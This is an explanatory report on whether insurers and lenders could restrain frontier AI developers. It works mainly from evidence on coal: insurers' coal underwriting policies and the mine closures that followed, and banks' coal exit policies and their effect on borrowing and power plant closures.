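# Insurers and lenders as a source of pressure on frontier AI developers

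## How can an insurer or a lender put pressure on a company?

Most companies of any size rely on insurers to pay for accidents and lawsuits, and on banks for loans. Insurers and banks usually judge clients one at a time, but many also have public rules against serving certain kinds of business. *Insurers' Underwriting Policies* (Carradori, von Meyerinck and Sautner, 2025) gives examples that include controversial weapons at Allianz, tobacco at AXA, and firms with poor human rights records at Generali. The paper calls such a rule an underwriting policy. Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to accept a risk, at what price and on what terms. A bank's equivalent rule is an exit policy. Economists have studied the effects of these rules most closely in the coal business.

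Since 2025 insurers have been excluding losses caused by AI from ordinary liability policies. This has raised the question of whether insurers and lenders could restrain frontier AI developers, the companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer that lost its insurance or credit might have to change what it does, or it might carry on as before while the public came to see it as a company that respectable firms avoid. Either effect depends on what insurance and credit do for a company.

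### What insurance and credit provide

Liability insurance pays what a company owes for injuring someone or damaging their property, up to a fixed limit, and normally pays for the company's legal defence as well. The basic product is commercial general liability insurance, which covers most everyday business risks except those removed by clauses called exclusions. Pollution and professional services are common exclusions. A company that faces those risks either buys a separate policy or self-insures, meaning it covers the losses from its own funds. Directors and officers insurance is a separate product that covers claims brought against managers and board members personally.

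Insurance policies are short, so an insurer that wants to stop covering a company can usually wait a few months and decline to renew instead of cancelling. About 95% of the policies that Carradori and colleagues collected for US coal mines ran for one year.

*What is reinsurance and how does it work?* (2023), in the trade publication PropertyCasualty360, explains that the law requires insurers to hold enough capital to pay future claims, which limits how much cover they can sell. Insurers loosen that limit by buying reinsurance, which passes part of their liabilities to another insurer. *Reinsurance* (2024), by the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, lists other reasons to buy it, including protection against catastrophes and withdrawal from a line of business. A company's cover can therefore depend on a reinsurer it has never dealt with. If reinsurers drop a class of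 risk, the company's insurer must carry all of that risk on its own capital, and may offer a lower limit or no cover at all, even if its opinion of the company hasn't changed. The market's capacity for a given risk is the largest amount of it that insurers are willing to cover.

Unlike an insurer, which promises to pay later, a lender provides money up front. Companies borrow to build things before the revenue from them arrives, and to get through months when they spend more than they earn. Many cover those months with a revolving credit facility, which lets them borrow up to a limit, repay and borrow again. Large companies borrow from groups of banks through syndicated loans or sell bonds to investors. Debt is by far large companies' largest source of outside finance, according to Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013), in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, a University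 of Oxford report that WWF-UK helped to fund.

### Why a sold share is different

Campaigners have more often asked investors to sell their shares. When a university sells its shares in an oil company, somebody else buys them, and the company has as much cash as before. In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) see only two ways the sale could still matter. The new owners might vote for better conduct, but this is unlikely because the owners who cared most have just sold. Or the share price might fall far enough to raise the company's cost of capital, the return it must offer investors, so that some projects are no longer worthwhile.

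Berk and van Binsbergen calculate that second effect from the fraction of the market that socially conscious investors hold, the fraction of companies they avoid, and how closely the avoided stocks move with the rest. In the United States, such investors hold less than 2% of stock market wealth and avoid about a quarter of firms. The two groups of stocks move so closely together that other investors need little inducement to swap one for the other. The cost of capital therefore rises by 0.44 basis points (0.0044 of a percentage point), or about $44,000 a year on a billion dollars of investment. They argue that socially conscious investors would have to make up over 80% of the market to matter.

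A bank that declines to lend, or an insurer that declines to renew, puts more direct pressure on a company because it withholds something from the company itself. But the logic above still applies. Berk and van Binsbergen also expect refusing to fund profitable projects to have little effect, because plenty of other investors will step in. Ansar and colleagues think the same of bank loans in rich countries, though they call the loan market "clumpier" than the stock market. In 2012 five banks had 40% of the world's syndicated lending, so a campaign has fewer lenders to persuade. Insurance differs from most capital because, as Carradori and colleagues point out, the law often requires companies to have it, and a company that cannot find it may have to stop operating.

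### Two reasons to turn a client away

Suppose a company wants $50 million of liability cover for a year. The insurer estimates a 2% chance of a claim for the full amount and no chance of a smaller one, so the expected loss is 0.02 × $50 million, or $1 million. The insurer adds $150,000 for its expenses and the cost of the capital it must set aside, and $100,000 for profit, and quotes $1.25 million. In a textbook on insurance pricing, Werner and Modlin use the term "fundamental insurance equation" for the principle that the premium should cover expected losses, expenses and the insurer's target profit.

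Now suppose nobody knows the 2%, and the evidence fits a probability of 0.2% as well as one of 20%. The expected loss could then be anywhere from $100,000 to $10 million. Actuaries can add a charge for uncertainty, but a premium that was safe at the top of that range would cost the client more than a fifth of the sum insured, and a client who believed in the bottom of the range would never pay it. So the insurer declines to offer cover. It may also decline because of accumulation risk, the danger that one cause produces claims from many clients at once, so that premiums from clients without claims no longer cover the losses. Both reasons are actuarial, meaning that they concern the claims the insurer expects to pay.

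An insurer may refuse the client with the known 2% risk even though the premium covers that risk, because taking the client would bring costs unrelated to claims. Carradori and colleagues call these non-actuarial costs and trace them to pressure from retail customers, investors and the wider public, which can damage a brand or make it harder to hire. For example, an insurer that has publicly promised not to cover this kind of company might expect to lose $400,000 of profit from household customers if it broke the promise, while the policy would earn it only $100,000.

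In the model that Carradori and colleagues build, an insurer serves a sector only if

Σ(P − μ)Q − Φ(K) − Ψ(E) − F ≥ 0.

P is the premium and μ the expected loss, both per unit of cover, Q is the amount of cover, and the sum runs over all clients in the sector. Φ(K) is the cost of capital, Ψ(E) is a reputational cost that grows with the insurer's exposure to the sector, and F is a fixed penalty for having any clients in the sector after promising to have none. In the example, the first term is $250,000, the cost of capital and expenses is $150,000, Ψ is zero and F is $400,000, so the insurer loses $300,000.

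Because F is a lump sum, whether the insurer stays depends on how many clients it has. Five identical clients would bring in $500,000, and the insurer would stay with or without the promise. This is one reason to expect a specialist to remain in a sector that a general insurer leaves.

If an insurer charges $300,000 more, a rival that made no promise can still quote $1.25 million. In the United States, changing a price also often means changing rates filed with state regulators, who expect an actuarial justification, so Carradori and colleagues regard non-renewal as the more direct course.

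Nobody has observed this reputational harm directly, but there is indirect evidence consistent with it. Carradori and colleagues find that insurers based in countries with strong climate policies adopt coal rules more often, and that insurers with no stock market listing or few household customers adopt them less often. A bank reasons similarly, but considers the chance of default instead of the chance of a claim.

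### Price, conditions and refusal

A provider can also charge a company more instead of refusing to serve it. In the model of Carradori and colleagues, the insurer's price includes reputational costs that grow with each client. The insurer multiplies these costs by ε/(ε − 1), where ε is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%. If ε is 5, an extra $100,000 of such costs adds $125,000 to the premium. The fixed penalty F affects whether the insurer serves the sector, but not the price it charges. Vague unease among customers should therefore make cover more expensive, while a public promise should make it unavailable. Higher prices are mostly an annoyance for a rich company. Ansar and colleagues expect higher borrowing costs to barely reduce the value of oil companies, and to matter only for marginal projects such as complex deep offshore drilling.

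An insurer or lender can also keep doing business with a company on the condition that it changes. Allianz, for instance, restricts cover for companies that exceed a set share of coal in their business, but exempts those with credible plans to move away from it. Banks write comparable terms into loan agreements. Conditions let the provider specify the change it wants, whereas a higher price leaves the company to decide whether to change anything.

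An insurer or lender that stops doing business with a company loses its influence, because it has nothing further to withhold. Ansar and colleagues make a similar point about selling shares, which may pass to owners less interested in pressing the company. An exclusion is a partial refusal, in which the insurer keeps the client but declines to cover one kind of loss.

### When does a refusal bite?

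According to Carradori and colleagues, a coal mine can keep operating as long as its insurers together provide the minimum cover that regulators require. Suppose the minimum is $100 million and five insurers each offer $30 million. If one leaves, the mine still has $120 million. If a second leaves, it has $90 million and must close unless one of the remaining three offers more or a new insurer joins. Without a legal minimum, the mine could keep operating at its owners' risk even if all five left.

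Three tests for any company follow from this.

An insurer or lender has more influence over a company that needs its service. The law can create that need, as it does for US coal mines. So can a contract, when a customer, landlord or lender insists on proof of cover. A company that spends more than it earns must also find the difference somewhere, while a company with large reserves can insure itself and borrow nothing.

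A company can more easily replace a lender or insurer that withdraws where finance is plentiful. Ansar and colleagues contrast the United States, where corporate bonds amounted to 111.8% of national output, with India, where they amounted to 1%. They concluded that fossil fuel borrowers in the United States, Britain or Japan had little reason to fear losing a few banks, but that in a developing country one or two departures could do real harm. This was a theoretical forecast made in 2013, and they had no loan data to test it. Replacing an insurer also depends on whether the remaining insurers can find the capital to take on what the others have dropped.

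The pressure depends partly on whether enough providers act together. Non-actuarial costs differ from one insurer or bank to the next, so by default some leave and others see an opportunity to replace them. Even if the five banks with 40% of syndicated lending had all left, their competitors would still have had the other 60%. Ansar and colleagues allow for a tipping point, however, because lenders tend to copy each other and a few departures can create a general belief that nobody lends to this kind of client any more.

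### Stigmatizing and disciplining

Disciplining a company means changing what it does by raising its costs, setting conditions or withholding something it needs. The three tests are about discipline. Stigmatizing a company means marking it as morally unacceptable, so that others avoid being linked to it. Ansar and colleagues borrow a definition from research on organisations, in which a stigma is a label for "a fundamental, deep-seated flaw that deindividuates and discredits the organisation". Deindividuating means that people judge the company only as a member of a bad category and not on its own record, so a stigma can affect a whole industry, including firms that have behaved well.

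Insurers routinely change how companies behave without harming their reputations. For example, an insurer can get a factory owner to install sprinklers by refusing to renew the fire cover until they are in place. A company's reputation also doesn't suffer when an insurer drops a risk because it cannot estimate the odds.

Tobacco comes close to being an industry that was stigmatized without losing its access to money. Most people would call it stigmatized, yet Ansar and colleagues count only about 80 organisations, out of more than 1,000 that might have done so, that substantially sold their tobacco shares over three decades, and the industry's cash flows boomed. The fossil fuel campaign may be similar. In *Impacts of the fossil fuel divestment movement*, Bergman and Foxon report interviews in which even the campaign's critics acknowledged that it had changed public discourse, though that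 is different from cutting off companies' money.

A bank's or insurer's reason for refusing a company does not determine the effect of the refusal. A bank that leaves because of a campaign may deprive a small borrower of its only loan without the public hearing of it, and the public may mistake a purely actuarial refusal for a moral judgment. Stigma can also lead to discipline later, through legislation. In almost every campaign that Ansar and colleagues reviewed, from apartheid South Africa to tobacco, campaigners had won restrictive legislation against the firms they targeted. Ansar and colleagues credit the campaigns, but legislators may have been responding to the same grievances, and the two explanations are hard to separate in a review of past cases.

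## What happened to coal mines when insurers withdrew cover?

In 2017 several environmental groups began a campaign, first called Unfriend Coal and later Insure Our Future, to persuade insurers to stop covering coal. A new mine or power station needs a lot of outside money, and investors are unlikely to provide it if the project cannot get insurance against expensive accidents. In Fortune (2022), Peter Bosshard, who wrote the campaign's report that year, called insurance "the Achilles heel of the fossil fuel industry".

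The French reinsurer SCOR announced a coal policy in September 2017, and Zurich and AXA followed later that year. Carradori and colleagues date the policies of Generali, Allianz, Swiss Re and Munich Re to 2018. Chubb was the first big American insurer to adopt one, in July 2019. AIG and Travelers did so in early 2022.

Coal Action Network's *How global insurers compare on fossil fuels in 2022* (2022) reports that the campaign had by then counted 41 coal exit policies among insurers worldwide, up from 35 a year earlier. The campaign also publishes a yearly scorecard of about 30 leading insurers and reinsurers, so the 41 must include companies outside that group. *Within Our Power* (Khan, 2024) assessed 30 companies for the most recent scorecard and found that 25 restricted coal in some way, one more than the year before.

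### How the policies differ

Of Khan's 30 companies, 18 refuse to cover new coal mines and power plants, but only 6 refuse to cover the companies that develop them. An insurer that refuses only new projects can still insure the rest of a developer's business. Eight plan to leave coal altogether, by 2030 in Europe and other rich countries and by 2040 elsewhere. On the campaign's ten-point scale for coal policies, Allianz scores 7.6 and Chubb 1.2. Five companies, including Berkshire Hathaway and Starr, have no restrictions and score zero.

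By the end of 2019, 13 of the 30 insurers on the scorecard had adopted coal restrictions, but only three of them limited cover for existing coal production, according to Insure Our Future's *Insurers accelerated the shift away from coal, new study finds*. Allianz, which has one of the stricter rules, has refused since 2018 to sell or renew stand-alone cover for thermal coal mines, which supply power stations. It still covers mines that supply steelmakers.

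Other insurers set thresholds for the whole company. In 2019 Zurich promised that, after two years of talks with clients, it would stop insuring any company that earned more than 30% of its revenue from mining thermal coal or mined more than 20 million tons of it a year. A company with one modest mine and a large business in something else would fall below both thresholds. Several insurers also exempt cover that protects workers from these limits.

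Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many separate firms sell insurance, has the weakest policy on the list. Khan gives it 0.1 out of 10. DAS INVESTMENT's *3 deutsche Versicherer unter den Top 10 beim Klimaschutz* reports that Lloyd's published a coal policy in 2020 and later declared it non-binding.

As written, most of these policies did not apply to an existing coal mine in West Virginia. Insurers might have stopped covering such mines anyway, or they might have kept covering them while getting credit for having a policy.

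### Comparing insurers of the same mine

Insurance contracts are private, but the federal Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires American coal mine operators to show state regulators a certificate of liability insurance before they can get or renew a permit. Carradori and colleagues filed public-records requests with the states for these certificates back to 2014. Nine states sent complete records in a standard format, covering 698 mines that produced 79% of American coal between 2014 and mid-2024. More than three-quarters of these mines are in West Virginia and Pennsylvania. Kentucky, Ohio and Texas are missing because their agencies do not use standard forms.

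Each certificate lists the insurers, the kinds of cover and the dates, but not the premium. The full set contains 13,935 insurance policies from 56 insurance groups, 12 of which adopted a policy on coal during the period.

The researchers first compared insurers that adopted a coal policy with insurers that did not, before and after the adoption. Adopters ended up with 16% fewer mines, or about 3.7 mines each, and 66% less coal by weight. An earlier version of the paper, *Insurers' Carbon Underwriting Policies* (Sautner, Carradori and von Meyerinck, 2025), used a smaller set of policies and mines and put the fall in weight at 56%. The estimate for weight is therefore rough, though the 16% was the same in both versions.

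This comparison is flawed because a mine that is running out of money, or has just had a serious accident, may lose its insurers whatever they think about coal. If insurers with policies against covering coal happened to insure more of these mines, they would appear to be leaving because of those policies.

To avoid this problem, the researchers compared different insurers of the same mine in the same quarter. Suppose a mine has two insurers, one that adopts a coal policy and one that never does. Trouble at the mine would give both a reason to leave, so if only the adopter leaves, that trouble is unlikely to be why. The comparison is possible because a typical mine dealt with four insurers over the decade and had 1.8 at any one time.

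The researchers followed every mine and insurer pair that ever appeared together on a certificate, and cover was in force in 41% of the quarters they observed. After an insurer adopted a coal policy, its relationships with mines became 12.7 percentage points less likely to be active, relative to the same mines' relationships with other insurers. That is a fall of almost a third from the 41% average.

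The timing is also about what one would expect if insurers were letting one-year policies lapse. The two kinds of insurer behaved alike before adoption. The gap between them was 8.2 points in the second quarter after adoption, 17.3 points after about a year and 23 points after about a year and a half.

The study's design exaggerates the gap. When the adopter leaves, the mine will often ask its other insurer to provide more cover, which makes that insurer more likely to stay. The researchers acknowledge this and say that the 12.7 points measure how differently the two insurers behaved, not how much cover the mine lost.

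They also found that insurers with stricter policies left more often, and that adopters mostly kept their workers' compensation business, which pays miners injured on the job. The cuts fell mainly on cover for harm to outsiders from the mine's operations. An insurer worried about its reputation would make that choice, since few people will criticise it for paying injured miners.

### Who replaced the insurers that left?

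If other insurers had taken over all the lost business, the coal policies would have changed only which companies insured the mines. To check, the researchers counted a mine as exposed if at least one of its insurers between 2014 and 2016 later adopted a coal policy. This fixes the group before any policy existed, so insurers' later choices about which mines to drop cannot affect it.

After the first adoption, every 100 exposed mines had on average 34.5 fewer relationships with insurers that had coal policies and 22.1 more with insurers that did not, so about 36% of the losses went unreplaced. The remaining insurers wrote more types of insurance for the same mine, but not enough to make up the difference. The net fall in the number of insurers, about 7%, is only just statistically significant.

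Over the whole period, the number of mines covered by insurers that never adopted a policy restricting coal cover rose from about 200 to about 600. Smaller or more specialised insurers such as Houston, BrickStreet and Argonaut provided much of this cover.

The researchers give several reasons why mines did not fully replace the cover they lost. In 2014 only 32 insurance groups covered coal mines in the sample, and six of them, which insured about half the mines, later adopted policies restricting coal cover. A new insurer needs a licence in each state where it sells, and must set aside capital before selling cover. It also knows less about a mine than the insurer that has covered it for years. Although insurance contracts last a year, the average relationship between a mine and its insurer in the data lasted about three and a half years. A mine that loses its cover has to find a replacement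 quickly or stop work.

Mines could in principle have insured themselves, but fewer than 20 of the certificates show a mine doing so, which the researchers put down to cost and regulatory requirements. Bigger fossil fuel companies find it easier. Khan reports that captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they insure, provided about $10 billion of cover to the fossil fuel industry in 2023, on top of a commercial market of $22 billion.

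### How many mines closed?

About a year after one of its insurers adopted a coal policy, a mine was 2.8 percentage points more likely to be abandoned than a mine whose insurers never adopted one. In an average quarter, 11% of all mines in the sample counted as abandoned.

For every 100 exposed mines, the policies led to about three abandonments beyond the 11 expected from the sample average. This is a small effect for a campaign that wanted to end coal mining, though it is large compared with what the economics of selling shares would predict. Operators also rarely reopen a mine once they have abandoned it.

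Carradori and colleagues attribute the closures to the law, which requires even a profitable mine to close if its cover falls below a minimum. Coverage limits vary little between mines because state law largely sets them, which suggests that many mines buy about as much as they must. The result is therefore a poor guide to how companies that can operate without insurance would respond to losing it.

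The estimate of three per hundred averages over mines that lost an insurer and mines that didn't. To isolate the effect of losing cover, the researchers used insurers' adoption of coal policies as an instrument, meaning they counted only the loss of cover that an adoption would predict. They estimated that losing an adopting insurer raised the chance of abandonment by about 6 percentage points, and that losing one that nobody replaced raised it by about 12, which would roughly double the average rate.

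These two figures deserve less confidence than the rest. The link between adoption and lost cover is only moderately strong statistically, and the researchers call the magnitudes indicative. The 12-point figure also includes quarters in which a mine had no insurance at all. A mine that closed for some other reason no longer needs insurance, so closure may have caused part of the loss of cover. The method deals with this only if having an adopting insurer affected closures solely through insurance.

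The evidence for an effect on output is weaker still. The paper's 2025 abstract said that affected mines reduced output. In the July 2026 version, the authors describe the output results as noisy and interpret them cautiously. One calculation gives a fall of 24% among mines that stayed open, but it is based on fewer than 70 mines, and another gives no clear effect. The withdrawal of cover closed a few mines, but there is little sign that it changed how the others operated.

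### Did the coal policies cause the closures?

American coal has been in decline for years, so a sceptic might argue that insurers dropped some mines because the mines were already failing, and that the coal policies happened to be introduced at the same time.

The researchers tested three other explanations for the closures. If insurers had dropped mines that were worth little, closures should have been concentrated among small and unproductive mines. If insurers had dropped mines that had become dangerous, closures should have been concentrated among mines with many accidents. Neither pattern appeared. If mining had become unprofitable, closures should have been more common where coal sold for less, but the effect was stronger in states with higher coal prices, where the estimates imply an increase of about 5.5 points. There was no increase in the other states.

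The first two results are weaker evidence than they seem, because with only about 300 mines, a real difference between large and small ones could easily go undetected. The price result is more persuasive because it points strongly in the opposite direction. The workers' compensation result is also useful evidence, since an insurer that thought a mine had become more dangerous would be unlikely to choose to keep paying for its injuries.

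Another objection is that an insurer may have decided to leave American coal for ordinary business reasons and then announced the decision as a climate policy. Its cover would still fall after the announcement, in mines of every kind, while the other insurers stayed, just as the researchers found. Comparing insurers of the same mine rules out changes in the mine as the cause, but not a change of plan at the insurer. The researchers acknowledge that their method assumes an insurer that adopted a climate policy would otherwise have behaved like the mine's other insurers.

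At least two insurers reduced their coal business without having a coal policy. Berkshire Hathaway, which has never adopted one, cut its cover of coal mines considerably. AIG dropped a number of mines in late 2019, according to Insure Our Future, but did not adopt a coal policy until March 2022. Some insurers evidently had other reasons to withdraw, perhaps including the prospect of future claims over climate damage.

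However, insurers under less public pressure were less likely to adopt coal policies, by about 31 points for specialists and about 42 for insurers with no stock market listing. If the policies were only a cover for business decisions, these insurers would probably have had just as much use for them. The simplest reading is that pressure from the public and from investors mattered, and that it pushed some insurers in a direction they were already inclined to go. Many insurers left coal only after insuring it had become embarrassing.

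The small comparison group is another reason for caution. Exposed mines make up 89% of the observations used to estimate closures, which leaves only about 35 of 317 mines whose insurers never adopted a policy. The result depends on how typical those 35 are. The estimate also changes with the method. It is 4.2 percentage points when the researchers use all the mines over the whole decade, but 2.4 points, and not distinguishable from zero, when they average over the first year and a half after adoption. A calculation based on the share of a mine's insurers with coal policies also gives a positive but uncertain result. All the methods point to more closures, but "about three in a hundred" is best read as the middle of a wide range.

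### Zurich, Lloyd's and AIG

Some of the insurers that took over abandoned business had their own policies on coal. In a commentary on the 2025 version of the study, Insure Our Future reports that Lloyd's increased both the number of mines it insured and the amount of coal they produced. Zurich kept the amount of coal it insured steady for five years and significantly increased the number of mines it insured from the end of 2019. It took on more than three-quarters of the mines that AIG had just dropped.

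The campaign says Zurich had 4.8% of the American workers' compensation market in 2023 but insured 13.8% of the country's coal mines. It argues that Zurich's share of the mines may therefore not be explained by its being a major provider of workers' compensation, which its policy exempts and the campaign does not oppose. The campaign says it cannot tell whether Zurich broke its own rule, because it doesn't know which companies own the mines.

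Insurers' coal policies still left them much room to cover mines in 2022. Five insurers (AIG, Liberty Mutual, Lloyd's, Swiss Re and Zurich) covered 41% of American coal production that year, according to DeSmog's *Despite Climate Promises, Insurance Companies Are Still Covering Coal*. Carradori and colleagues' dates show that all five had announced coal policies by March of that year. AIG covered the most, insuring seven mines that produced about 28% of the country's coal, the trade publication Insurance Business reported. Having a coal policy is evidently a poor guide to whether an insurer covers coal, even if insurers that adopted policies covered less as a group than they had before.

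Insurers could leave coal at little cost. Carradori and colleagues found no change in total premiums at insurers that adopted coal restrictions, and no clear effect on their profits or share prices. Meanwhile, the number of environmental incidents that RepRisk, a data company, recorded against them fell by about one a year, or 38%. Khan calculates that commercial fossil fuel business of every kind brings in less than 2% of premiums at 28 large insurers. Coal's share is smaller still, yet some insurers barely withdrew.

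Much of this evidence relies on scorecards from Insure Our Future, a campaign that wants insurers to leave coal and has an interest in reporting that its efforts work. Its staff gave the researchers access to the data and answered their questions. The researchers state that they did the analysis independently and that no outside party reviewed the results before they released the paper.

The main findings do not depend much on the campaign's judgement, because they are based on whether and when each insurer adopted a policy, and the researchers collected the dates themselves from company websites and news reports. The finding that stricter policies led to deeper cuts depends on the campaign's judgement of what counts as strict. The researchers also assume that the 40 insurance groups missing from the scorecards had no coal policy, which they checked through news searches and discussions with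 the campaign. If a few of those groups did have one, the study would probably understate the effect.

### What mining companies say

Carradori and colleagues cite annual reports, filed between 2020 and 2023, in which CONSOL Energy, Arch Resources, NACCO Industries and Alliance Resource Partners warn investors that climate-related restrictions could leave them without insurance. The companies describe this as a material risk to their continued operations. American companies have a legal incentive to list anything that might go wrong, so these warnings do not show that a company has lost its cover or expects to.

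A consultancy's 2022 study for North Dakota's insurance fund found that several members of the Lignite Energy Council, a coal trade association, had received notices that their insurers would not renew their policies. Other mine operators have said they were caught off guard.

The evidence on new mines and power plants comes mostly from the Insure Our Future campaign. Its *Global insurers make coal increasingly "uninsurable"* (2020) reported that coal companies faced premium increases of up to 40%. Four years later, Khan wrote that new coal projects outside China were increasingly uninsurable. The campaign reasonably expects to have a greater effect on new projects than on existing mines, since most of the insurers' policies apply to new projects, but nobody has measured that effect as Carradori and colleagues did for existing mines.

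Companies are still planning new coal projects. In 2025 they cancelled 76 and announced 257, according to research by the German environmental group Urgewald, reported in RSE Magazine's *Charbon : 95% des entreprises sans plan de transition selon Urgewald* (2026). Chinese companies account for about 70% of the planned power capacity. Chinese insurers can cover that capacity, and the large state insurer PICC scores zero on Khan's scale.

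### Has the withdrawal lasted?

The certificates stop in mid-2024, so we have no comparable measurement of what insurers have done since. In the December 2024 scorecard, Khan described a year of "stalled underwriting progress", in which hardly any insurer adopted new restrictions and most scores barely moved. Exceptions included Zurich, which extended its restrictions to new mines producing coal for steelmaking, and Generali, which restricted cover for much of the oil and gas business.

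Insurers' enthusiasm for net-zero underwriting has faded since their net-zero alliance collapsed. In February 2025 S&P Global quoted one industry source who said it had been "top of agenda" among executives a few years earlier but no longer was. Work had shifted to emissions reporting, transition plans and the business opportunities in cleaner energy.

However, insurers that lose interest in restricting coal do not necessarily return to covering it. Allianz and Zurich both published statements in 2025 that kept their coal restrictions, and Khan's count of 25 insurers was the highest the scorecard had recorded. Most of the policies will probably survive through 2025 and 2026, with few insurers tightening them, but this is an inference from company statements, which have been an unreliable guide to what insurers do. Most of the mines that closed will stay closed regardless.

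Banks adopted coal policies over the same years, but mines do not need a bank's permission to operate. Banks worldwide still provide about $117 billion a year to coal companies, roughly the same as in 2021, according to Canadian Mining Journal's *Coal bank financing holds near $117 billion despite pledges*.

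## What happened to borrowers when banks refused to lend?

A coal company that loses a bank can legally keep mining, so the loss matters only if the company needs to borrow and cannot find another lender. Economists disagree about how often that happens. Berk and van Binsbergen expect other investors to replace any money that leaves a profitable business. Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales likewise argued in 2022 that divestment does little because capital is easy to replace, and that shareholders who stay and vote can achieve more.

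The main evidence on the other side is *Measurement and effects of bank exit policies* (Green and Vallee, 2025), which found that coal companies borrowed less and closed power plants earlier when their banks adopted policies against coal. Green and Vallee argue that bank loans are harder to replace than shares. A long-standing lender knows how a company's managers behave in a bad year and what its collateral is worth. A new bank has to learn this, and may wonder why the old one left. Some lending is also regional, so a company may have only a few banks to choose from. Green and Vallee expect a refusal to matter only if the company also depends on outside money.

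### CONSOL Energy's credit line

CONSOL Energy, one of the American coal companies that had warned investors about losing insurance, saw its revolving credit limit fall from $400 million to $260 million when it renewed the facility, according to September 2024 slides by Green and Vallee. Nine of the fourteen original banks, including Citibank, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs, dropped out. They had provided about $282 million of the old limit. Four of the remaining five raised their commitments by a total of about $39 million, and five new lenders, including City National Bank of West Virginia, offered $103 million.

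CONSOL therefore replaced about half of what it lost, mostly by finding smaller banks. The case doesn't show how much of the fall was due to coal policies, because a bank may also leave a coal company that looks like a worse risk, and the company may have wanted a smaller facility. Green and Vallee had to compare many companies to separate these explanations.

### How strict were the banks' policies?

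Banks' coal policies vary as much as insurers' do. Green and Vallee started with a list kept by Reclaim Finance, a campaign group, and collected 126 policy statements that 82 banks issued between 2014 and 2021. They then turned each statement into a set of rules that a computer could apply to any loan (Green and Vallee 2024, draft).

They then listed 14 kinds of coal financing, such as money to build a power plant for a new customer, or an ordinary loan to an existing customer that earned at least 20% of its revenue from coal. A bank's score is the share of the 14 that its policy forbids. The Japanese bank MUFG refuses to finance new coal power plants, which rules out two of the 14, so it scores 0.14. Barclays also plans to stop lending to companies that depend heavily on coal, with a threshold that tightens in 2025 and 2030. Its policy will eventually rule out 13 of the 14, for a score of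 0.93.

In 2020, most banks with policies were closer to MUFG than to Barclays. Like the insurers, they stopped financing new projects before they dropped existing clients. Of all the banks with policies, 73% refused to finance a new power plant for a new customer, but only 19% refused an ordinary loan to an existing power company with substantial coal revenue, and 15% refused one to an existing mining company.

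Large banks and European banks adopted the strictest coal policies. How much a bank had lent to coal, and whether that lending was growing or shrinking, did not reliably predict its policy. Jamet and colleagues found much the same in a sample of 111 banks from 31 countries. Size was the only bank characteristic that mattered, though the energy policies of banks' home countries also mattered a good deal. These findings make it less likely that banks announced policies simply because their coal loans were going bad. Jamet and colleagues also described the policies as partial, with lending to coal still high.

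To check whether the banks kept their promises, Green and Vallee compared different banks' lending to the same company in the same year, as Carradori and colleagues compared insurers of the same mine. Banks with strict policies lent significantly less than banks with weak policies or none, especially to companies that earned most of their revenue from coal.

### Did coal companies find other lenders?

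If the remaining banks had lent more, the companies would have been no worse off. To test whether this happened, Green and Vallee scored each company's exposure to its banks' policies. They averaged the later policy scores of the banks that had financed the company between 2009 and 2013, before any of the policies existed, giving more weight to banks that had supplied more.

Suppose one company borrowed 70% of its money in those years from a bank that later scored 0.9, and the rest from a bank that never adopted a policy. Its exposure is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63. A similar company that borrowed 10% from the strict bank has an exposure of 0.09. If the first company's borrowing falls further after the policy begins, the policy is a likely cause, because neither company could have chosen its banks in 2009 with the policy in mind. Economists call this a shift-share design, where the shares are the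 old lending relationships and the shifts are the later policies.

The researchers compared companies of similar size in the same country, so a national climate law or a general fall in demand for coal would affect both sides of the comparison. The 486 companies in the sample produced about 75% of the world's coal and owned 76% of its coal power capacity. The banks that adopted policies had previously supplied 60% of the industry's debt financing.

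In the 2024 draft, a company with one standard deviation more exposure (roughly the typical difference between companies) issued 20% less debt a year. In the later slides, the figure is about 15%. At least half of the companies had almost no exposure, so neither figure applies to a typical coal company.

Both figures are also less exact than they look. Many companies issue no debt in a given year, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logarithms. The resulting percentages depend partly on whether debt is counted in dollars or in millions. An easier result to interpret is that one standard deviation more exposure made a company 3.2 percentage points less likely to issue any debt in a year, a fall of 5.6% from the usual rate. Companies that did issue debt raised about 9% less, though that could be chance. Together, the two effects would reduce the amount raised by about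 14%.

Small companies and companies that earned most of their revenue from coal had the largest falls, both about a third. The estimated fall for large companies was 14% and not distinguishable from zero.

Green and Vallee found no sign that exposed companies issued more shares or turned to banks without policies. The slides show a slight rise in borrowing from lenders that aren't banks, but not enough to replace the lost bank loans. Coal companies might also have borrowed privately in deals that the databases miss, but when the researchers read the legal filings of 38 listed American companies, they found only 41 missing transactions, worth 1.4% of the recorded total. Unlisted companies and companies in other countries may have done more unrecorded borrowing.

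Ten banks account for 88% of the weight in the estimate, and the Dutch bank ING alone accounts for 37%, although it had supplied less than 1% of the industry's debt. If ING's former clients had unrelated reasons to borrow less after 2015, the estimate would be too high. Green and Vallee found no sign that exposed companies' borrowing was already falling before 2014, which is reassuring but does not rule this out.

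Remarks by the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal fit the findings. According to ECGI's *The Invisible Hand Bids Adieu to Coal*, a summary of the study, he called the company's banking relationships strong in 2020, but by 2023 he was saying that coal producers found it increasingly difficult to attract outside funding.

### Did coal power plants close earlier?

Green and Vallee also followed about 4,100 coal-fired generating units from before 2015 until their owners closed them or the data ended. After 2015, a unit whose owner had one standard deviation more exposure was 41% more likely to close in a given year. For example, if the less exposed unit had a 2% chance of closing, the more exposed one had a chance of about 2.8%. Before 2015, there was no difference in their chances of closing.

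In the United States, the European Union and Australia, where governments publish emissions for each plant, exposed owners' plants also emitted less while still open, probably because they ran for fewer hours. The evidence for lower emissions is weaker than for closures.

Mining companies accounted for most of the fall in new borrowing, and power companies showed no clear fall, yet power companies closed plants. (The researchers did not have comparable data on mines.) Green and Vallee attribute this to power companies' ability to borrow for projects other than coal plants, which the banks' policies allow. A power company would then raise as much money as before and close its coal plants sooner. Outstanding long-term debt did fall at both power and mining companies, which suggests that the policies affected both. Power companies that already planned to leave coal may also have tended to use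 the banks that later adopted strict policies, but the absence of any difference before 2015 makes this less likely.

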